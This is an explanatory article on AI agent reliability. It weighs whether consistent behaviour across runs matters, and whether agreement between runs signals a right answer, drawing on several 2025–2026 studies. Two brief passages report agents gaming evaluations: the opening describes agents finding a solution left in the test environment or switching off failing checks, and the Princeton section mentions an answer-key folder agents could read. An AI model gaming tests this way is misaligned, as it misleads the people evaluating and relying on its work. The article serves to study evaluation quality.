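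When every run of a task fails, engineers should check the task before blaming the model. In Anthropic's experience with leading models, a 0% success rate over many runs most often means the task is broken. In a typical case, the prompt doesn't specify where to save a script, but the grading software checks only one folder.

The engineer should also read some of the matching runs to check that they don't agree just because they all copied the same solution file. NAAIMES warns that agents sometimes score well by finding a solution left in the test environment, or by switching off the checks that would fail.

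## The view that repeatable behaviour is a condition of trust

Some engineers treat repeatable behaviour as a condition of trust. They think a system that handles the same job differently each time isn't ready to work unsupervised, however good its average performance is. They argue that ordinary things engineers do with their tools become much harder when a tool's behaviour keeps changing. They don't assume that matching answers are right.

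Debugging is harder when behaviour isn't repeatable. Suppose the beam prompt leads the system to omit the safety factors in one run out of five, and somebody notices an undersized beam. With an ordinary program, the engineer would enter the same inputs, see the error again and trace it. With this system, each rerun has an 80% chance of not showing the fault, so the engineer would need 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After rewording the prompt, the engineer would need another 14 runs without the fault to show that it had become rarer.

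Inconsistent behaviour also makes agents harder to audit and budget for. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that produced the consistency scores above, imagine an airline agent that approves a refund in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two, given the same customer facts and policy. An auditor who reviews one approval learns little about the next request, and the airline may have to explain to a court why it treated identical customers differently. They also imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Such variation makes the agent's running costs unpredictable, even if both analyses are correct.

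An average success rate hides all of this, including the difference between the even system and the split one. Rabanser and colleagues consider the split kind far more manageable, because engineers can fix the failing tasks or keep the agent away from them. That's true for recurring jobs, but an engineer with a new job doesn't know whether the split agent will fail at it, so both kinds offer the same chance of success.

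### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues looked for demands that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars, railways and industrial plants. They found four:

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way under the same conditions? | Aviation standards require deterministic flight-critical software |
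| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions get worse? | Aircraft sensors have to work in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration |
| Predictability | Can anyone tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear risk assessments model thousands of possible failures |
| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours |

Consistency is on the list because good average performance is not enough in these fields. A reactor's shutdown system has to respond the same way, within a tight time limit, every time it is needed. But consistency has to be combined with the other three, since a shutdown system that fails every time is also consistent.

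In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues admit that they can't calculate this probability for AI agents. The calculation requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of jobs and fixed operating conditions, none of which exist for agents that browse the open web. They present their scores as a working substitute until the field can do better.

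The aviation target also shows how little repeated runs can establish. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation therefore also has to rely on other evidence, such as how the software was developed and the exact conditions it is meant for. An AI agent that met aviation's demand for repeatability would still lack most of the evidence that makes people willing to fly.

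### The Princeton study

The version of the study that Rabanser and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. The second consists of the 26 airline jobs from τ-bench that remained after the audit for errors.

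Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these ran at the provider's default.

Rabanser and colleagues then made the conditions harder. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, using typos and abbreviations to imitate real users. Software simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of the agent's tool calls. Another test changed date formats and renamed data fields. Each test's robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

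To measure predictability, the researchers had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then compared the ratings with its successes. They also used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

An early preprint miscalculated the outcome consistency score. With five runs per task, its formula gave zero to any task whose results weren't unanimous, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. In effect, the score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers spotted the error, and the ICML version uses the (2*p* − 1)² formula described earlier. In *New Paper*, their essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan quote scores that are too low because they come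 from the old formula.

The corrected figures are on the group's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It also describes three ways in which agents could have found GAIA's answers instead of working them out, all of which the group has closed. The simplest was a folder that held the answer key. Looking up answers would inflate consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that does so will be right every time. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, the group has stopped adding new models to its older leaderboard so that it can concentrate on reliability.

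### Did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models' accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Comparing those two ranges is a bit unfair. Most models score above 0.9 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, so that third has almost no room to rise. The gap to a perfect score is also 0.31 for the worst model and only 0.13 for the best, a fairly large improvement. It makes more sense to look at outcome consistency on its own.

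Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Correcting for the small number of runs, as described earlier, lowers this to roughly 0.44 to 0.84. The table shows uncorrected results for seven of the models. The GAIA results are from the tracker's *Benchmark* page, and its *Provider* page has both sets of results for Google's models.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
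|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 59.0% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 71.8% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. At a score of 0.60, between 42% and 63% of the tasks had both successful and failed runs, depending on how evenly the runs were split. The pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also show a large gain in accuracy and a small one in consistency.

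Outcome consistency in Google's models rose by 0.10 or more on both benchmarks from the 2.5 generation to the 3.1 and 3.5 models. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reliability plateau as industry-wide, which is too strong for outcome consistency.

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, ties for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA while getting 87% of its runs wrong. Its low accuracy partly explains its high consistency. If a model's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is the score it gets if every task has the same success rate. On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. On τ-bench, where *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 20.5%, the minimum is 0.35. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy, but a very weak model's low accuracy guarantees it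 a large part of its score on this one.

### Are smaller models steadier?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a problem. On both benchmarks in the table, each of Google's smaller, cheaper Flash models matches or beats the Pro model next to it on outcome consistency.

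The evidence for the explanation is weak. Rabanser and colleagues class both Pro models as reasoning models and ran them at Google's default temperature, but apparently ran the Flash models at zero. Some of the difference may come from that setting. Temperature may also account for some of the trend over time, because most of the reasoning models are recent.

The τ-bench set also has only 26 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73 and 2.5 Pro scored 0.66, which is about the gap that would appear if three tasks had one failed run each instead of none. These results don't show that size makes a model erratic, but a buyer still shouldn't assume that a large model is steadier than a small one.

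### Paraphrases and faults

Rewording the task hurt performance more than most of the simulated technical problems did. On GAIA, paraphrasing cost Gemini 2.5 Flash 31% of its normal accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash 12%, while one model lost nothing. On τ-bench, paraphrasing had little effect on most of the leading models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the airline agent on τ-bench having only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent on GAIA that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search.

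Some of GPT-4o's paraphrases may have changed the task, though. One prompt in the appendix asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. Another paraphrase, from a stronger level of rewording than the main results use, drops "checked" from "3 checked bags", although airlines treat checked and carry-on bags differently. The scores therefore reflect changes in the question as well as sensitivity to wording.

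The results for faults look better than they should because few faults reach the agents. Most models score close to 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. But in their published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten gets past the retries, so the agent receives an error on roughly 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would see no errors in about four runs out of five, so the test can't show much about how agents handle them.

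The agents' reported confidence didn't make up for their inconsistency. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at predicting which tasks they will get wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than random for deciding which results to accept. This weakens the case for an agent that always fails on the same tasks, since its confidence often doesn't show whether a new task is one of them.

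### Would enough capability make consistency redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider it practically vacuous to argue that engineers should just wait for accuracy to rise. They accept that a model that is always right is always consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The minimum score from earlier shows how quickly the objection gains force:

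| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

Two systems with 80% accuracy, roughly that of the best models in the study, can differ greatly in consistency, but at 99% accuracy they can differ very little. By this measure, the objection becomes correct well before accuracy reaches 100%.

Consistency still matters at 99% accuracy. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day at that rate gets ten wrong. If the errors always involve the same kind of refund, the airline can send that kind to a person, but if they are scattered at random, somebody has to check all 1,000 or accept the losses. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before consistency stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

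They offer no derivation for those thresholds, and they admit they could be wrong about the pace. On the preprint's figures, a straight-line projection would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much effort as going from 90% to 99%, though they acknowledge that this is a guess. In late November 2026, the tracker's newest models were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May, so it can't be used to check the pace for anything released since.

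Part of the original case for repeatable behaviour would hold even if agents were perfectly accurate. An agent that always gets the right answer can still cost fifty times as much on one run as on another, or take steps that an auditor can't follow.

### Does the route matter if the result is right?

Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents take similar actions in varying order, and see it as a weakness in planning. On GAIA, consistency scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for action types and from 0.53 to 0.79 for action order.

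The pattern is less surprising than it looks because, by definition, the score for order can never be higher than the score for types. Two runs that take the same actions in the same order must have the same mix of types, but the mix can also match when the order differs, as in the earlier bug-fixing example. Some gap between the scores was therefore almost inevitable, and only its size is informative.

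Taking varied routes also doesn't seem to prevent a model from reaching the right answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on GAIA, but its order score of 0.61 was in the bottom half of the 15 models. A model with 26% accuracy had an order score of 0.76.

Rabanser and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a coding agent that adds input checks to a login form, sometimes starting with the web page, sometimes with the server and sometimes with the tests. The varying order makes the work harder to review and undo, even when the code is right. But an agent that can take several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. The researchers let users leave the trajectory scores out of the total, and note that for brainstorming even varied results are desirable.

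Trajectory scores are also a poor way to catch a missing compulsory step, because an agent that skips the step every time is perfectly consistent. In another of their examples, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine, but an impostor could use the same gap.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They used two benchmarks, with one agent set-up (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its actions) for each, and a different set-up could produce quite different scores. Using temperature zero may also have made some agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

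They also warn that a good reliability score is necessary but not sufficient for deployment. Developers can optimise for the score without fixing the underlying faults, and an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want. How much consistency is needed depends on the job. They accept that a coding assistant can be useful with only moderate reliability, because a programmer reviews its suggestions before using them.

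Rabanser and colleagues are less careful when they apply their scores to real failures. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and they suggest that low outcome consistency would have revealed it giving different answers to the same question. But if the chatbot had given every business the same illegal advice, it would have had a perfect consistency score.

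## The view that agreement between runs is evidence of a right answer

A stronger view is that when separate runs agree, their answer is probably right. Most tasks have one right answer, or a few, and many wrong ones. A system that can do the task should arrive at a right answer each time, while one that is guessing should give different answers.

Under simple assumptions, agreement between runs is strong evidence of a right answer. Suppose each run independently has a 75% chance of being right on every task, and a wrong run picks at random from ten wrong answers. Three runs will all be right 42% of the time and will all give the same wrong answer about once in 6,400 tries, so a unanimous answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

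That system is even, in the sense used earlier. A split system with the same accuracy is right on every run for three tasks in four and wrong on every run for the fourth. If it also repeats the same wrong answer each time, its runs always agree, and a unanimous answer is right 75% of the time, as often as a single run.

### What a match is worth

Real systems fall between these two. The value of a match depends on how often runs agree on right answers and how often they agree on wrong ones. Suppose a system is right on 75 tasks out of 100, and three runs agree on 70% of those. The table shows the results of selective acceptance, in which the engineer accepts only the answers on which all three runs agree.

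| | Runs agree on 30% of the wrong ones | Runs agree on 80% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7.5 | 20 |
| Coverage (share of tasks accepted) | 60% | 72.5% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87.5% | 72% |

Agreement is useful evidence in the first column, but in the second, three runs give the engineer worse answers than one run would have.

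The same calculation is quicker with odds. The system starts at 3 to 1 in favour of being right, and agreement multiplies those odds by 70/30, which gives 7 to 1, or a probability of 87.5%. If runs agree more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right, the multiplier is below 1 and agreement makes the answer less likely to be right.

The starting odds matter too. On harder tasks, where the system is right only 30% of the time, the same multiplier of 70/30 raises the odds from 3:7 to even. A beam that five runs agree on is therefore less likely to be right for an unusual roof than for an ordinary floor, even if the multiplier is the same.

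### Accepting only unanimous answers

The best evidence for this view comes from Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). Mehta gave agents 200 questions that require combining facts from two of ten supplied passages. The agents could search for a passage, open it and submit an answer. Each of four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024 and the other three from 2025, so newer models have replaced all four.

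The last two columns below follow from the others. They give the chance that two more runs repeat a first answer when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | One run right | Majority of three right | Unanimous answers right | Coverage | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 64% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 67% | 41% |
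| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 66% | 62% |

For the first three models, selective acceptance raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points while still accepting more than half of the answers. Requiring five matching runs from GPT-5 raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, but cut coverage to 48%.

Agreement between final answers barely helped with Gemini 3 Pro, which repeated its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. At first, more than 99% of the model's runs took identical actions, because the service wasn't fully applying the temperature setting. Mehta got the runs to vary by changing a second sampling setting. The similarity of Gemini's actions then predicted success better than it did for any other model, but agreement between its final answers remained a poor guide. Before relying on agreement, an engineer should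 at least check that the settings allow runs to differ.

Selective acceptance also rejects many correct answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rule withholds about 38 answers out of 100, and about 27 of those would have been right. This may be worthwhile if a wrong answer would cause serious harm, but somebody still has to do the withheld tasks.

Agreement between runs was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than asking the model how sure it was. Mehta compared the two with a score called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On 100 of the questions, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

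### Why voting helps less than filtering

In Mehta's results, taking the majority answer added at most 2 points, while answering only when all runs agreed added far more. Withholding an answer only requires detecting that something is wrong, while voting requires finding the right answer when the runs disagree. Mehta thinks voting does little for agents because an early wrong step commits a run to a wrong path, and other runs tend to take the same step.

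*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered a prompt and then three reworded versions of it. The software counted how many of the three new answers matched the first and tried a replacement if too few did. This agreement score ranked answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. However, the procedure used more than four times as many calls as a single answer and didn't change the outcome of any task.

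There is no contradiction, because the change in accuracy is

share of tasks where a replacement fixes an error − share of tasks where a replacement spoils a right answer

If the model replaces one wrong answer with another, both terms are zero, however well the score identified the error. Sethi also found that many tests of such schemes are too small to detect any benefit. In one of Sethi's own tests, replacements could have fixed at most four errors, but the statistical test needed at least six changes.

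### When two programs disagree

Engineers can prove a version of the argument for code, because when two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to define a measure called incoherence, which is the probability that two programs, written independently by the same model for the same task, give different outputs on a randomly chosen input.

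Let *E* be the probability that one such program is wrong on a random input, and *I* the incoherence. The outputs can differ only if the first program is wrong or the second one is. The probability of that is at most *E* + *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*

Suppose a model writes many beam calculators, and two of them picked at random disagree on 10% of inputs. On average, the calculators must then be wrong on at least 5% of inputs. An engineer can learn this without knowing the correct beam for any span.

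Disagreement proves that there is an error, but the inequality doesn't rule out an error when the runs agree. If every calculator leaves out the safety factors, the incoherence is zero and the error can be 100%. Agreement can still be good evidence of a right answer, but experiments have to measure how good.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2025 models such as Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in two popular sets of short Python problems, and the researchers ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs.

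| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where no disagreement appeared | 19% | 5% |
| Correlation with true ranking of the 16 models | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with true error, task by task | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Incoherence is therefore an excellent way to rank models without an answer key, but a much less dependable way to decide whether to accept a particular program. On MBPP, programs that never disagreed were still wrong on almost a fifth of inputs.

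Disagreement reveals more errors when the programs vary more. It revealed 54% of the faulty MBPP tasks when GPT-4o wrote its programs at a temperature of 0.2, and about 80% at a temperature of 1. An engineer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent results therefore also loses some of the disagreement that would reveal errors. Comparing more programs also reveals more errors, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, two programs revealed about 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

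Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but they assume that each task has only one correct behaviour. Two beam calculators that use different floor loads can disagree even when each is right for its own building. In that case, the fault may lie in the prompt.

### Consistent errors

A consistent error is a wrong result that a system repeats in all or nearly all of its runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as consistent only when all 16 of a model's answers to a question, one at temperature zero and 15 at temperature 0.5, are wrong and mean the same thing.

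They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, all from 2024, on trivia and school science. As the models got larger, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They then tried to detect the errors by measuring how much the sampled answers varied in meaning. This worked well on inconsistent errors, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but on consistent errors the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

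Tan and colleagues selected the errors in the second result because the answers didn't vary, so a detector that looks for variation was bound to miss them. The trend with size is more important. For example, a weak model might give 75 right answers, 20 inconsistent errors and 5 consistent ones, while a strong model gives 90, 5 and 5. If the runs agree on all the right answers, selective acceptance gives 94% accuracy with the weak model and 95% with the strong one. Agreement is therefore about as reliable with either model, but it improves accuracy by 19 points for the weak model and only 5 for the strong one, which makes fewer inconsistent errors.

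Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a case with very little left to gain. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (2025), with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

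On GPQA Diamond, the filter of at least 80% agreement gave these results:

| Model | Majority right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority right on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The model was only 4 points more accurate on these questions than on the full question set, because its samples reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the questions it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the full question set and its samples agreed less, so their agreement was stronger evidence of a right answer.

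The 48% figure comes from questions that were very hard for GPT-4.1, which got 52% of them wrong overall, so nobody should expect the same error rate on routine calculations. Some of the questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. The students didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the test with dated versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than mini's did without being more accurate. Across all the models and both sets of questions, agreement correlated positively with being right, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

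Ding also ran a smaller test with newer Claude models, taking ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, 36%. Opus gave the most consistent answers but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, 58% against 63%. That gap is only two or three questions, too few to justify choosing one model over the other. The test does show that high agreement on wrong answers is not limited to one company's 2025 models.

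### Why more runs don't fix it

Some wrong answers are more likely than others. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing one wrong option and a 40% chance of choosing the right one, a majority vote among three runs will be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 51 runs will be wrong about 93% of the time. The runs can be statistically independent, like rolls of a loaded die, but they aren't independent evidence about the right answer because they all have the same bias.

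Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers is explained by a model's fixed preferences among answers. They used some of the runs to estimate each model's preferences on each question, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the results with a run they had held back. For GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, fixed preferences reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on wrong multiple-choice answers and 59–78% on the mathematics. For five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series, fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. The analysis doesn't identify where the preferences come from. The paper concludes that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

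### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more

Reasoning could make agreement between runs more trustworthy, because fewer answers are wrong. It could also make agreement less trustworthy, because a long chain of reasoning might lead each run to the same wrong answer. Comparing a reasoning model with another model can't settle the question, since the two usually differ in size and training too.

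Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which let the user turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Althoubi ran each version eight times on every problem in five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

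The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if four wrong runs give A, A, A and B, three of the six pairs match, so the value is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one mathematics set and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond.

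Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so the comparison might have been between errors on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated it using only problems on which each version made at least two errors. One comparison had too few such problems to use, and the other nine all showed differences in the same direction.

Wrong answers became more alike, but there were also fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a majority vote on the main mathematics set captured about a quarter of the remaining possible improvement with or without reasoning.

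Agreement also remained a good way to rank answers, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.94 on that set with reasoning on and 0.95–0.96 with it off. The AUROC was lower on the other sets, at 0.81–0.83 and 0.87–0.89. Reasoning therefore weakened this signal only slightly in these two models.

### Nineteen coding tasks that GPT-5 always failed

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents five times on each of 50 real software bugs. GPT-5, a 2025 model, submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, it submitted a patch every time and every patch failed. The same thing happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed all of GPT-5's failures.

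Mehta also claims that the agents misread each bug the same way every time. The evidence is that the five failed patches for a bug resembled each other far more than they resembled patches for other bugs. This comparison is weak because any two attempts at the same bug will probably edit the same file, and perhaps the same function, whatever the programmer thinks is wrong.

A fairer comparison is with how similar an agent's patches for the same bug usually are. Mehta gives those figures separately, and they appear to use the same scale, on which 1 means identical:

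| Model | Patches for different bugs | Patches for the same bug, all bugs | Patches for the same bug, where all five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

GPT-5's failed patches were no more alike than its patches in general. Only Claude's were more alike than usual, and that result is an average over seven bugs. These figures don't support the claim that repeated failures were typically repeated misreadings.

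The claim may still be true of some bugs. In one, a library for astronomers was silently converting a table column into another type, and the fix was to delete four lines. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead added a warning and left the conversion in place. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Comparing the text of the five patches can't show whether they really agreed, but running them on the same inputs would.

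This affects how strongly the study counts against agreement, because five submitted patches can all fail without doing the same thing. An engineer who compared what the patches did might have found that they behaved differently, and caught some of the errors.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Two independent runs are unlikely to both arrive at 117.3 kNm by luck, but they might both choose option C out of four that way. Althoubi calculates the effect of lucky guesses for Gemma-3-12B, a small 2025 model that got about 39% of GPQA Diamond right. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, more than half of its right answers were lucky. In that case, no score computed from its outputs could separate lucky right answers from unlucky wrong ones, which limits the AUROC to about 0.74.

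A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can also depend on the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority choice had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini avoided option D, whatever it contained. An engineer who asks a system to choose from a list of beams should therefore change the order of the list between runs. If the answers still agree, that is better evidence of a right answer than agreement between identical prompts.

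The published rates will not carry over exactly to an engineer's own work. Engineers can measure their own rates directly by running tasks with known answers three times each and counting how often the runs agree on right answers and on wrong ones. Measuring agreement on wrong answers takes many tasks, because a system with 75% accuracy has to do about 80 to produce 20 wrong answers. If the runs agree on 6 of those 20, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. In the earlier example, that range would put the accuracy of unanimous answers between 80% and 94%.

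Agreement is also useful for deciding how many samples to take. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as there was a clear consensus used 60% fewer samples on average, with the same error rate as taking all 50. The consensus was often wrong, but the remaining samples wouldn't have changed it.

### Does a different model add independence?

If runs of one model share a bias, engineers can check its answers against another model's. The share of errors this catches depends on how often the second model is also wrong on the questions the first gets wrong, and how often it then gives the same wrong answer. If the second model is wrong on half of those questions, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, the two models will agree on 30% of the first model's errors. Disagreement will expose the other 70%.

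That distinction explains why published figures seem to conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were consistent.

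The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% also includes the questions that the second model got right, and there were probably many of these because that model, Llama 3.1 70B, is much larger. Some of the matching among the best models may also come from faulty answer keys, since two good models that are both marked wrong by such a key will tend to have given the same answer.

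Ding's data allow a rough comparison between rerunning a model and consulting a second one. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions that were also given to the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6. A Claude model would therefore have confirmed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of GPT-4.1's errors, whereas GPT-4.1's own samples reached 80% agreement on about 71% of its errors. A second model is a much better check than more runs of the first, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's.

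Engineers tried the same idea on human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and tested the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

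Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit survives when language models write the programs. They used 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. A score of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it didn't help. These are the scores for votes among five programs:

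| What varied | Same for all five | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helps most, while changing the prompt hardly helps. Even mixed groups get less than half the benefit of independence. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where an engineer would most want a second opinion.

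The strength of the models matters as well as their independence. Votes among programs from a single model were more reliable overall than votes among programs from different models (0.94 against 0.91), probably because the single-model groups contained more programs from the strongest models. Adding a weak model makes the errors more varied, but partly because it adds more of them.

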